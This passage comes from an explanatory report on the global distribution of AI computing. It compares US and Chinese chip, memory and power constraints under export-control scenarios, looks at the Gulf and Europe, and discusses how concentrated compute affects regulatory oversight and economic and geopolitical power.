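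Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two camps. Anthropic and others who want strict controls argue that AI may soon be able to develop its own successors, so a lead of several months could be decisive. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China does too. Nvidia's Huang expects a more gradual process. He argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

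Some evidence supports Huang's side. After official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing, at least in rated speed. But Huawei cannot yet make up for the lost Nvidia supply. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk found signs that Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models, and they can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

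Rhodium Group compared the installed computing in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including rented chips:

| US policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rentals through American cloud companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Enforce strict controls | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

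Strict controls leave China further behind in every scenario, which supports the case for them. By 2030, however, how well China's factories do matters about as much as American policy. The scenarios assume a rate of Chinese production, so they cannot show whether strict controls would make China build factories faster, as Huang fears. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict and loose controls.

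### Does China's electricity make up for fewer chips?

Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's average power generation, half the percentage it is of America's. China is also adding power plants much faster, so it can more easily run chips that waste electricity.

China doesn't have enough chips to make full use of this advantage. If Chinese companies' 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of their computing, they have about 6 million in total. Even if all of those were in China and each used twice as much power as an H100, they would need only about 17 GW of IT power.

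Memory is the tightest limit on making more AI chips. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which together would give Nvidia about a 100-fold advantage in computing.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the supply of processors. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for them. But without enough memory, most of those processors could not be made into useful AI chips.

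Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

China may have more computing than outsiders can see. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound. Still, China's power supply probably won't make up for the chip shortage before 2030. If Chinese factories solve the memory problem in the 2030s, cheap and plentiful electricity could become a major advantage.

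### The Gulf and Europe

Gulf states have money and energy, but they depend on American technology. The Abu Dhabi and Humain plans add up to 6.9 GW, about 7% of a 100 GW world total. OpenAI and its partners planned the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, so the Emirates would not fully control how even a large campus there is used. War is also a risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the worldwide buildout.

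Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing but around 25% of the world's economic output, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. In the scenario's more ambitious version, Europe's share of computing reaches 15% by 2031. Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031, even if governments had committed to it in 2026. If the world total were 100 GW, Europe would need 15 GW, or about 45% of Britain's average power generation.

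| | Share of AI computing | Electricity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% since 2022 | 30 GW is 5% of average generation | Slow grid connections |
| China | About 10% since 2022 | 30 GW is 2.5% of average generation | Too few advanced chips |
| Europe | About 5% | 30 GW is 50% of France's average generation | Limited power and a late start |
| Gulf states | No separate estimate | 6.9 GW of AI capacity planned | Reliance on American chips |

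### Oversight and power

Concentration makes AI easier to oversee. Thousands of people from many organisations build a gigawatt-scale site, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch AI therefore considers the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project misleading. Five companies control 71% of the computing, so a regulator could also learn a great deal from their customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for rules that make providers identify their customers, because the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses its computing.

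Satellite images rarely show who is using the chips, though, and they help little with small clusters. The 760 H100s in the November rule need only about 1.1 MW, so officials would have to find a cluster of that size through sales and rental records.

The same concentration gives a few companies great economic power. *Market Actors*, an analysis of competition in AI, values the seven largest technology companies at $22 trillion, or 19% of the world's stock market, and finds that six of them are closely tied to the growth of AI computing. When chips are scarce, the companies that own them can choose which competitors to supply.

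Governments gain power too. The November rule lets American officials decide how much computing a Chinese company may rent in Malaysia. Technology figures also influence governments, and Rhodium Group expects US chip policy to depend partly on which of them have the president's attention.

The AI Futures Project makes the strongest claim about military and political power, arguing that if AI progress in the next few years determines the future, enforcement of chip controls could decide whether the United States or China dominates it. It adds that people who doubt this should still care about enforcement, because advanced chips can also run narrower military systems. It would prefer the two countries to stop racing and agree on rules for developing AI.

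National totals may understate China's position in such a race. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts 10% of the world's computing into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. That would narrow the United States' fivefold national advantage to twofold at most. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan (2026)). If he is right, China has less reason to concentrate its chips this way.

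Open-weight models would weaken any one company's or government's control, but they would make oversight harder, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have already copied. They might not spread power evenly between countries. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that efficient open-weight models and Chinese-made chips could move the centre of AI development from the United States to China.
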